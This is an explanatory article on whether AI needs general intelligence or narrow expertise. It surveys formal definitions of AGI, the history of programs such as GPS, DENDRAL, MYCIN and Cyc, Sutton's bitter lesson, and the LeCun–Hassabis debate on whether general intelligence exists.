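# General intelligence or narrow expertise: which does artificial intelligence need to solve important problems?

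## What does it mean for an intelligence to be general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI and several other companies say their goal is to build it. They hope that a system able to do or learn almost anything would speed up science and help with problems that people have failed to solve. Critics reply that both people and machines solve hard problems through deep knowledge of one field, and that generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for important work.

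Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and can reason with general knowledge. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Definitions have multiplied since, and much of the disagreement over whether AI needs to be general comes from people using the word to mean different things.

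### Four senses of the word

People call a system general by at least four criteria, and a system can meet one while failing the others. The most obvious criterion is that it can do many tasks now. An office computer with a hundred separate programs meets it, though none of the programs can learn a new task. A newborn child can do almost nothing yet but can learn a great deal.

"General" may also describe a method. The standard procedure for training a neural network works on photographs, recorded speech or chess positions, but running it on labelled pictures of cats and dogs produces a program that can only sort cats from dogs. Or the word may refer to training data. A large language model learns from a vast range of text, but a company can fine-tune it (train it further on narrower material) until it only flags abusive comments.

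The hardest distinction in defining general intelligence is between doing tasks and learning to do them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what it can do, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Murray Shanahan, in a 2015 book, asked for AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes replacing AGI as a goal, sorts published definitions by this distinction and by the scope of the tasks, from anything at all to the important things that humans can do. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) raises the same difficulty by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child adapts quickly but would make mistakes that the adult avoids.

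### Breadth and level

How many tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Suppose there are ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. System A scores 90 on the first two and 0 on the other eight, while System B scores 18 on all ten. Both average 18, but they can solve different problems. Only A can solve a problem that requires a score of 80 on the first task, and only B can solve one that requires 15 on every task. Neither can solve a problem that requires 80 on the third task.

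We can't predict which problems a system will solve from its average performance alone, and calling it "more general" says little in its favor unless we also know how well it performs. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

### Formal definitions

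Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychology and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from the whole history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment μ, such as a game or a maze, responds to each action with a new observation and reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward at 1, and E is the set of all environments within this cap that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest such description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a complexity of 10 bits gives a weight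 of 1/1,024, and 20 bits gives about a millionth. The weighted total, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is one of infinitely many environments and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nine times in ten the learner takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher because it can exploit some simple regularity in almost every environment.

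This ranking is only as good as the weights. If chess got nearly all the weight, Deep Blue would rank near the top. The weights come from Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects that justification for the weights. In addition, no program can compute K exactly, so any real test has to approximate the measure, as Legg and Veness set out to do in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

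Universal intelligence requires far more than human breadth. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially high on a measure of it, since much of the brain specialises in signals from the human senses. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has accused the AI researcher Yann LeCun of confusing human breadth with universal intelligence, in a public exchange over whether humans are general at all.

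Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a different complaint. Developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so the skill reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

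The average covers the scope of tasks the tester chooses. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is how much the tester values reaching that level. C is one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the courses that end in success, so a learner that succeeds only half the time scores lower. P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner contains before training starts. E here stands for experience, the relevant new information that training supplies, measured on the same scale as P.

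Generalisation difficulty (GD) measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the solution is still missing given the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program also works in the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score.

Suppose two systems always solve a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. They end with the same skill, but the first counts as twice as intelligent on that task. A chess program whose makers wrote its skill into it scores close to zero, and Chollet credits the intelligence to the makers.

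Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the ability to handle entirely new tasks anywhere within human experience, and does not consider universality beyond that a reasonable goal. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet also concedes that when the whole aim is to do one specified task, performance on that task is the right thing to measure. This matters for solving problems because a patient who needs a diagnosis, for example, has little reason to care how efficiently the system learned medicine.

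Both formulas combine breadth and level into one number. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates them in a grid. The rows are levels of performance: emerging (about the level of an unskilled person), competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (the 90th), virtuoso or, in newer wording, exceptional (the 99th), and superhuman. For English writing, for instance, the comparison group is adults fluent in English. The two columns are narrow and general, and a general system must reach its row's level on most cognitive tasks.

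Morris and colleagues classify DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and the ChatGPT of 2023 as only "emerging AGI". They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, so how general a system is depends on the target. If the target is 80, System A reaches it on two of the ten tasks and System B on none. If the target is 15, System B reaches it on all ten.

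The grid's two columns are a crude measure of generality, though. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five degrees instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid makes generality an either-or property.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, offer a continuous measure. They arrange test items by difficulty, h, and write ψ(h) for the share of items of that difficulty that an agent gets right. Then:

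Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Generality: Γ = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. M is larger when an agent's successes are on harder items, so the spread is large for an agent that solves some hard items but misses easy ones. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5, an M of 12.5, a spread of 0 and infinite generality. An agent that solves half the items at every difficulty from 0 to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its M is 25, its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. A general agent in this sense can be quite weak, but it solves everything easier than the hardest items it can solve.

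Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found such holes in real programs. On puzzles that ask for the next letter in a series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 human participants. They solved some difficult series but missed easy ones with a different pattern. Among people, greater capability did not come with less generality. The correlation between the two was 0.36 for the participants in the letter puzzles and close to zero for 496 people solving mazes. The method's weakness is that its results depend on how difficulty is measured. When the researchers compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, a neural network was the most capable under one measure of difficulty and a linear classifier under another.

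### Uneven abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any scale of general intelligence can rank minds overall. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. But there are a great many goals and environments, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weight them. For any model that gives a system one score, another equally plausible model will give it a very different score.

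Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses are not grouped as human ones are. An image classifier may identify objects under a huge range of conditions, yet fail on a picture with changes too small for a person to see. They compare this to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A high IQ test score is equally weak evidence that an AI has general intelligence. In people, skill at the test's puzzles may go along with wider abilities, but the same may not be true of AI.

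The argument is a strong objection to a single score such as the one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), where 100% means matching a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. It is a weaker objection to comparisons between systems. If one system beats another on every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, and a hospital can weight tasks by what it needs done. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people on almost any plausible metric. Burnell and colleagues avoid a single score by comparing a system with a sample of adults on each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition.

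### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to feel "that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition or a test. The best evidence for their claims was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called this meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI.

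In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that the benchmark covers only part of human intelligence, and that he expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Others disagree about when AGI arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that it came with the first language models, because people could ask them an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

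These people could agree on every test result and still disagree about AGI. Agüera y Arcas uses the term to mean breadth, Bach to mean efficient learning, and Walsh to mean human-level ability without gaps. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Necessary or sufficient for what?

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always follows from it. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run, but not sufficient, since the battery may be flat. One counterexample disproves either claim. Generality is therefore not necessary for solving a problem if a narrow system solves it, and not sufficient if a general system fails at it.

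Whether something must be general to be intelligent depends mostly on how intelligence is defined. Legg and Hutter include breadth in their definition, so Deep Blue could not score highly under it, however well it played chess. Anyone who calls Deep Blue intelligent is using a different definition, and an experiment will not settle which definition is right.

System A solves its problem without breadth, and System B has breadth but fails, so breadth is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving a given problem. It is still an empirical question how many different skills a real problem such as finding a new drug requires, and how good a system must be at each.

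The comparison changes when there are many unforeseen problems to solve, because nobody knows which tasks will come up. Suppose the next problem is equally likely to involve any of the ten tasks. If it needs a score of 80, A has a two-in-ten chance of solving it and B has none. If it needs 15, B is certain to solve it and A still has a two-in-ten chance. Breadth is an advantage once the system scores high enough to solve the problems that come up. The ability to learn matters most here, since nobody can train a system for a problem that no one has thought of. People could also build a new specialised system for each problem, in which case the comparison has to include the cost and time of building them.

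## Why did early AI turn from general problem solving to expert knowledge?

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to use a single procedure to solve any problem a person could describe to it in the right form. Twenty years later many AI researchers were building programs that did one job each, and were asking expert chemists and doctors how they did those jobs. Researchers changed their approach because GPS could work on many kinds of problem, but only on small ones.

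### The General Problem Solver

GPS kept the facts about a problem separate from the procedure for solving it. The user described the starting position, the goal and the legal moves, and listed the ways a position can differ from the goal, from most to least important. The procedure, means-ends analysis, was the same for every problem. The program compared its current position with the goal, picked the most important difference and looked for a move to reduce it. If something blocked that move, clearing the obstacle became a new goal, and the program applied the same procedure to that.

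In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, three disks of different sizes are stacked on the left of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to get them all onto the right peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a disk on a smaller one. Suppose the user has told GPS that the larger a disk is, the more its position matters.

1. The most important difference is that the large disk is on the left peg instead of the right. The other two disks are on top of it and block the move.
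2. GPS therefore sets a new goal of getting the medium disk to the middle peg. The small disk blocks that move.
3. The next goal is to get the small disk out of the way. Nothing blocks it, so the small disk goes to the right peg and the medium disk to the middle one.
4. The large disk is now free, but the small disk occupies the right peg. GPS puts the small disk on top of the medium one and moves the large disk to the right peg.
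5. The most important remaining difference is the position of the medium disk. The small disk goes to the left peg, the medium disk goes to the right peg, and the small disk follows it.

The solution takes seven moves, the fewest possible. GPS needed no special procedure for disks and pegs, but the user had to tell it which differences mattered most.

In their book *GPS* (1969), George Ernst and Newell tested the program's range on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, a water-jug measuring puzzle, simple calculus integration and sentence parsing. Another was the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

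It was impressive that one program could do all this, but many of the tasks were tiny. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", pointed out in *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) that the river puzzle has only 32 potential positions, some of them illegal. Even the simplest search program can quickly find the answer, so success at the puzzle is weak evidence that a method would help with anything larger.

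GPS failed on larger problems because the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. If there are ten options at each step, there are a thousand sequences of three steps and a trillion sequences of twelve. Means-ends analysis avoids trying most of these when the list of differences is a good guide to the next move. Anyone can write such a list for the Tower of Hanoi after a few minutes' thought, but only an expert could write one for identifying an unknown chemical or diagnosing a disease, and that expert would be supplying much of what it takes to solve the problem.

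Newell stated in 1969 that there is "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". A method can exploit any extra fact about a problem, but it will then fail on problems where that fact doesn't hold. Suppose you have forgotten a four-digit code. Trying every number from 0000 to 9999 works for any code, but may take 10,000 attempts. If you know that the code is somebody's birthday, written as day and month, you need at most 366 attempts, but this method fails for any code that isn't a date. AI researchers call a procedure like trying every number a weak method, because it applies to almost any problem but gives little help with any particular one.

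Newell never gave up on generality. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), he increasingly worked on the limitations that kept early programs such as GPS from growing into a general theory of the mind. In his last decade he concentrated on a new general system called Soar.

### DENDRAL

A group at Stanford University made the opposite choice in Newell's trade-off. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan began work on DENDRAL, a program that identifies organic compounds. Its main evidence came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments with a beam of electrons and records how common fragments of each weight are. Many structures can share one chemical formula, so DENDRAL had to find the one whose fragments would match the record.

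Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), explain that they first tried to make DENDRAL as general as possible within its part of chemistry. The program generated every plausible structure for a formula, predicted each one's spectrum and compared it with the real one. This worked for some small molecules, such as the amino acid alanine, which has 216 possible structures. Rules about chemical stability left 50 of these, a crude check against the spectrum left 3, and the program ranked the right one first. For leucine, a larger amino acid with about 10,000 possible structures, 288 candidates survived the crude check and the right one tied for second.

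The number of possible structures rose steeply with the size of the molecule. The simplest kind of amine, a compound built around a nitrogen atom, has 8 possible structures with four carbon atoms, 1,238 with ten, 48,865 with fourteen and more than 14 million with twenty. The program generated too many candidates, and testing each one was slow.

Feigenbaum and his colleagues first tried to fix this with more general theory. They had the program apply its full theory of mass spectrometry whenever it added a piece to a structure, so that it could drop bad candidates early. Applying the theory took too long even for parts of molecules. The theory was also best at predicting what would break off the ends of a molecule, but the program built each molecule from the center outwards.

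They had more success with narrow rules that ran before the search began. Ketones, for example, contain a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom, with a combined weight of 28. One rule for recognising a ketone looks for two fragments whose weights add up to the weight of the whole molecule plus 28. The molecule tends to break on either side of the pair, and both fragments include the pair, so its weight is counted twice. For one ketone with 91 possible structures, the program with these rules generated only the right one. For amines, Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the program ran up to 30,000 times faster with specialised rules than with its most general methods.

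The best-known example is the formula C20H43N. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum listed how many structures remained as DENDRAL used each kind of information:

| Information used | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
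| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

The rules of thumb removed more than nine-tenths of the structures that remained when the program applied them, whereas first principles removed only about a sixth. The biggest reduction came last, from nuclear magnetic resonance, a second laboratory technique that can show how many methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogen atoms) a molecule contains and which atoms they are attached to. In the 1971 results, the compound with this formula has a nitrogen atom attached to two methyl groups and one unbranched chain of eighteen carbon atoms. The far end of the chain is a third methyl group. Any branch in the chain would add another, so no other structure fits the data.

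Lenat and Feigenbaum used these figures to show the power of knowledge, but the last step also depended on a new measurement from a second instrument. With the mass spectrum alone, DENDRAL still had more than a million candidates, and Feigenbaum and colleagues wrote in 1971 that human experts would do no better. A fairer account is that the new measurement supplied the missing evidence and the rules let the program use it.

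### The argument from human specialists

The 1971 paper also argues that people are the best general problem solvers we know of, yet their problem solving is "weak and shallow" outside their own specialities. A chess master is unlikely to also be an expert in algebra, because little expertise carries over between fields. If breadth doesn't make people experts, we shouldn't expect a general method to make a program into one. On this view, a system that is good at many things is a set of specialists plus a "big switch" that selects the right one for each problem.

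Feigenbaum and colleagues offered this as an observation about people, not an experimental result, and psychologists have since studied how far skills do carry over. They also didn't fully adopt the big switch. DENDRAL's special rules narrowed the search, but its general procedure could still carry out the search, and DENDRAL relied on that procedure alone when a compound belonged to no family with its own rules. They called this default "perhaps the most important position" on the switch. Without it, DENDRAL would have been useless for most of chemistry, where by their own account it performed like a novice or worse.

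Feigenbaum (1977) put the case more strongly in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. He quoted the passage about human specialists and wrote that all the evidence since had confirmed it, and that intelligent programs had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

His first example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from measurements of a patient's breathing. To build it, his colleagues removed all the rules about infectious diseases from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program that gave advice on infections. This left a simple procedure that starts from a possible conclusion, finds the rules that would support it and checks whether their conditions hold. The researchers then added 55 rules about lungs, which they had learned from a series of interviews with a specialist and which no medical textbook contained. According to one rule, there was strong evidence of emphysema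 if the patient had an obstructed airway, poor transfer of gas into the blood, unusually large lungs and too much air left in them after breathing out.

The team used 100 cases to work out the rules and another 150 to test them. The program's diagnoses agreed with an expert's in about 90% to 100% of the test cases, depending on the disease and on whether the severity had to match exactly or only within one degree. The project took less than 50 hours with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of other work.

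The test compared PUFF with an expert's opinion and didn't establish which patients had the diseases. But PUFF is better evidence than DENDRAL for the importance of knowledge, because its reasoning procedure came from a program for a different job. The same procedure could recommend antibiotics or diagnose emphysema depending on which rules it was given, and could do neither without rules.

### The knowledge principle

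These programs became known as expert systems, and by 1987 there were thousands of them in medicine, geology, finance, manufacturing and other fields. Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, drew a general conclusion they called the knowledge principle: a system performs a task with great competence "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb, but most of it has to be about the task's field. They thought that only a small part of it could be made general enough to apply across fields without losing most of its power.

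They proposed that performance rises unevenly with knowledge, with three thresholds. A system must first know enough to state the problem properly. For example, a program that cannot represent a chemical bond cannot begin to look for a molecule's structure. Above this minimum, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the last, until the system reaches the competence threshold, the level of an ordinary practitioner. Beyond that, extra knowledge mostly deals with rare cases and brings diminishing returns, up to the total expert threshold, where the system can handle almost everything the field knows how to handle.

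Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that as many again will take a system much of the way to full expertise. PUFF's 55 rules fit the low end of this range. However, they sketched their curve of performance against knowledge without plotting measurements from real systems, and the number of rules needed for each level would presumably differ a lot between tasks.

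If the estimates are roughly right, expert systems spread so quickly because a small team could question an expert for a few months and end up with something useful. The estimates also suggest that the approach would be hard to extend, because a few hundred rules are enough only for a narrow task, and somebody has to write a few hundred more for the next one.

Newell doubted that AI had changed direction as sharply as Feigenbaum believed. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he recalled that most early programs, like expert systems, had concentrated on a single hard task, such as chess or proving theorems. By his account, enthusiasm for generality was strongest between about 1965 and 1975, when researchers studied everyday reasoning with toy problems such as how a monkey can reach some bananas, and expert systems came after that. Newell also observed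 that expert systems often still used search, and that where they didn't, the problems were extremely easy for a program with so much knowledge.

Newell concluded that an intelligent system has to search among possible solutions and also search its own memory for knowledge to guide it. He warned that he was a partisan in this history, but DENDRAL supports his conclusion, since its rules narrowed the search and often left several candidates to compare.

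### Failure at the edge

An expert system could be excellent at its task but give absurd advice on problems just outside it. McCarthy gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would likely die of severe diarrhea long before the two weeks were up. The diarrhea needs its own treatment, for which MYCIN had no rule, and the program didn't indicate that its advice was incomplete.

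McCarthy accepted that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhea, and MYCIN's designers did rely on the common sense of the doctors who used it. This is a reasonable defence of MYCIN as an adviser, but it confirms McCarthy's point. The combination of doctor and program worked because the doctor had the general knowledge that MYCIN lacked.

AI researchers call this kind of failure brittleness. Lenat and Feigenbaum, who had done as much as anyone to promote specialised knowledge, took it seriously. They imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that decides a rusty old car has measles. They also described a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. A person would realise that the machine can still take large parts, while small ones might fall through the hole. A typical scheduling program can't adjust, because nobody expected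 the base plate to matter and so the program contains no description of it.

People also get worse outside their specialities, but gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on the general theory of electronics, then on experience with similar products, and finally on switching it off and on again. Lenat and Feigenbaum based their second proposal, the breadth hypothesis, on this. They argued that to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a system needs to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

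They saw no contradiction between the two proposals, since they still expected most of a system's power to come from knowledge of the task. They admitted that they had less evidence for the second, so they called it a hypothesis rather than a principle. It was still a large concession from two leading advocates of specialised knowledge. The knowledge principle explains performance on the problems that a system's builders had in mind, but they now held that specialised knowledge isn't enough when the system also has to cope with problems its builders didn't foresee.

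Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted a system that knew a great many things. They thought the reasoning methods of the day were good enough, and that computers lacked the knowledge that everyone shares. GPS was broad in a different sense, because it applied one procedure to many kinds of problems but contained very little knowledge of the world.

### Cyc

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) were already trying to give computers common sense, by which they meant the things that an encyclopedia assumes its readers know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Their paper, *CYC*, described a project to write this knowledge into a computer over the following ten years. Cyc was also to contain the facts found in encyclopedias, and methods for reasoning about both kinds of knowledge.

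One of these methods was analogy. Suppose Cyc had rules about both warfare and medicine, and had matched bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons. If it had a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could suggest creating one and fill in most of the details itself. Lenat and colleagues hoped this would make each new piece of knowledge easier to add than the last.

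By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that fewer than a million entries in Cyc would be enough to make a significant difference, and that the work would take a decade, about 200 person-years and $50 million. One of their estimates of the total used the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's figure of four new long-term memories an hour. A person lives nearly 200,000 hours by the age of 21, which gives a little under 800,000 memories. Once people had entered enough by hand, Cyc was supposed to learn faster by reading, and eventually to make its own discoveries.

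Lenat and Feigenbaum started by entering knowledge by hand because they believed that a system which knows little can only learn slowly, as it has little to connect new information to. Two of Lenat's earlier programs had made discoveries in mathematics and other subjects and then stalled, and he blamed the small amount of knowledge they had started with. He and Feigenbaum dismissed the hope that a program could learn everything from scratch, and included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of things that researchers wished were true.

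Reading never replaced most of the manual work of building Cyc. Lenat moved the project to a company, Cycorp, in the 1990s and led it until his death in 2023. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules, and Cycorp sold applications to businesses and government agencies, but Cyc did not become the common foundation for AI that Lenat wanted. By learning to predict vast amounts of text, large language models have picked up much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff entered by hand.

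This outcome is strong evidence against the belief that people had to write the first million entries themselves. If anything, though, it supports the breadth hypothesis, because language models have the wide general knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum said expert systems lacked, and they cope far better with unexpected questions.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of using rewards to train programs, drew what looks like the opposite lesson to the knowledge principle in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that use ever more computation have beaten methods with human knowledge built in, and by a large margin. In his view, researchers keep making the mistake of writing their own understanding of a field into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress then levels off. As computers get cheaper, a simpler program that relies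 on search or learning overtakes theirs.

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Newell had already noticed the beginnings of this in chess. Most attention was on everyday reasoning, but some researchers kept working on chess, and by 1975 highly successful programs were examining about a million positions for each move.

Lenat and Feigenbaum answered this in advance. A faster computer speeds up a search by a fixed factor, whereas knowledge can reduce the number of options at every step. With ten options at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Knowledge that rules out seven of the ten options cuts a twelve-step search from a trillion sequences to about 530,000. They allowed for exceptions where the target is fixed, such as beating every human at chess, and they were roughly right about chess.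 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 using an enormous amount of search and a good deal of chess knowledge from its makers.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that people have to write the knowledge. A program can learn which options to ignore, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing board games against itself. The extra computation then produces knowledge that shrinks the search. Sutton and the supporters of the knowledge principle can therefore agree that a strong chess program contains a lot of knowledge about chess, but they disagree about whether people should write it or the program should learn it.

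Learning requires data. A game program can generate its own by playing millions of games and recording who won, and researchers in speech and vision had huge collections of recordings and images. PUFF's builders had 250 patients and a specialist willing to help. With so little data, 55 rules from an expert were probably the better choice for a hospital in 1977. Sutton's argument doesn't contradict this, because it concerns which methods win in the long run as computation grows.

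Goldfeder and colleagues, who propose replacing AGI as a goal, object to the way people sometimes use the bitter lesson as a reason to build general systems. They argue that a system that needs less hand-coded knowledge of a field may still need to concentrate on that field. AlphaZero used a general method and contained no human strategy, but its makers trained a separate version for each game, and the version that plays chess can't play Go.

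The objection shows that general systems don't follow from general methods. It doesn't show that concentrating on one field works better. That would require comparing systems that learned from one field with systems that learned from many, and neither Sutton's examples nor Lenat and Feigenbaum's include such a comparison.

Specialised knowledge does not have to be written by hand, and much of the knowledge of mass spectra in DENDRAL, the most famous example of the power of expert knowledge, came from a computer. DENDRAL's builders found it tedious and expensive to get rules out of a chemist. By 1971 they had written another program, which deduced new rules from the general theory of mass spectrometry once people had chosen which part of the theory to use. DENDRAL's 1971 results for amines, including the one for C20H43N, used rules that this second program had deduced for that family of compounds.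 *DENDRAL*, a retrospective by Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), describes this kind of automation as the way the project sought generality.

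## Is general intelligence possible at all?

Feigenbaum and his colleagues wanted programs to specialise, but they called people the best general problem solvers we know of. Yann LeCun argued in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (December 15, 2025) that there is no such thing as general intelligence, even in people. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment.

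### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun objected that people say "general intelligence" when they mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. His main example was chess, where playing well requires exploring a branching tree of moves and replies. People are too slow and have too little memory to explore much of it, so "we suck at it". He also cited Moravec's paradox. Decades ago computers could already do calculus, which people find hard, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

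Hassabis called brains "extremely general". He found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, may not play perfectly, but he has limited memory and limited time for each move. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from.

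Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, replied that people have neither general nor universal intelligence. In their view, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They argue that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

The chess example doesn't settle whether general intelligence is possible, because LeCun and Hassabis judge human ability by different standards and can both be right about Carlsen. Measured against the best machines, people fail at chess, Go and arithmetic. But if a skill only has to be useful, an ordinary person can learn chess, plumbing, French and much more.

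They also disagreed more about the concept of general intelligence than about the AI systems of the time. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Hassabis thought current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that LeCun didn't think large language models would lead to human-level intelligence.

### The appeal to Turing machines

Hassabis mainly argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. A single such machine can run any program that any computer can run, and a person with enough paper and time could do the same by hand. Hassabis argued that a system of this kind could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

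But following a program is much easier than discovering one. A clerk could carry out every instruction in a weather-forecasting program without being able to work out those instructions from past weather. Computers are approximate Turing machines too, and have been since the 1950s, but that alone hasn't made them generally intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that real brains have finite memory, time and attention. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but even if that were true, people could handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. This is a good reply because Hassabis's argument gives a reason to think that a person or a machine could in principle solve any computable problem, but it doesn't show how many problems either could learn to solve in a lifetime.

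*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems AGI would have to reproduce. The usual reply is that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. According to the essay, this reply establishes nothing.

Even if the reply fails, AGI could still be possible. Engineers built aeroplanes without an exact model of a bird, and AI developers get most of a system's abilities by training it, without writing equations for the brain. A proof that AGI is impossible would have to cover every program that might match people across most cognitive tasks, including programs that work nothing like a brain.

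### Counting every possible problem

LeCun gave a more mathematical version of his argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If each fiber is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A detector, such as one for cats, answers yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible detectors. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them, and LeCun concluded that "we are ridiculously specialized".

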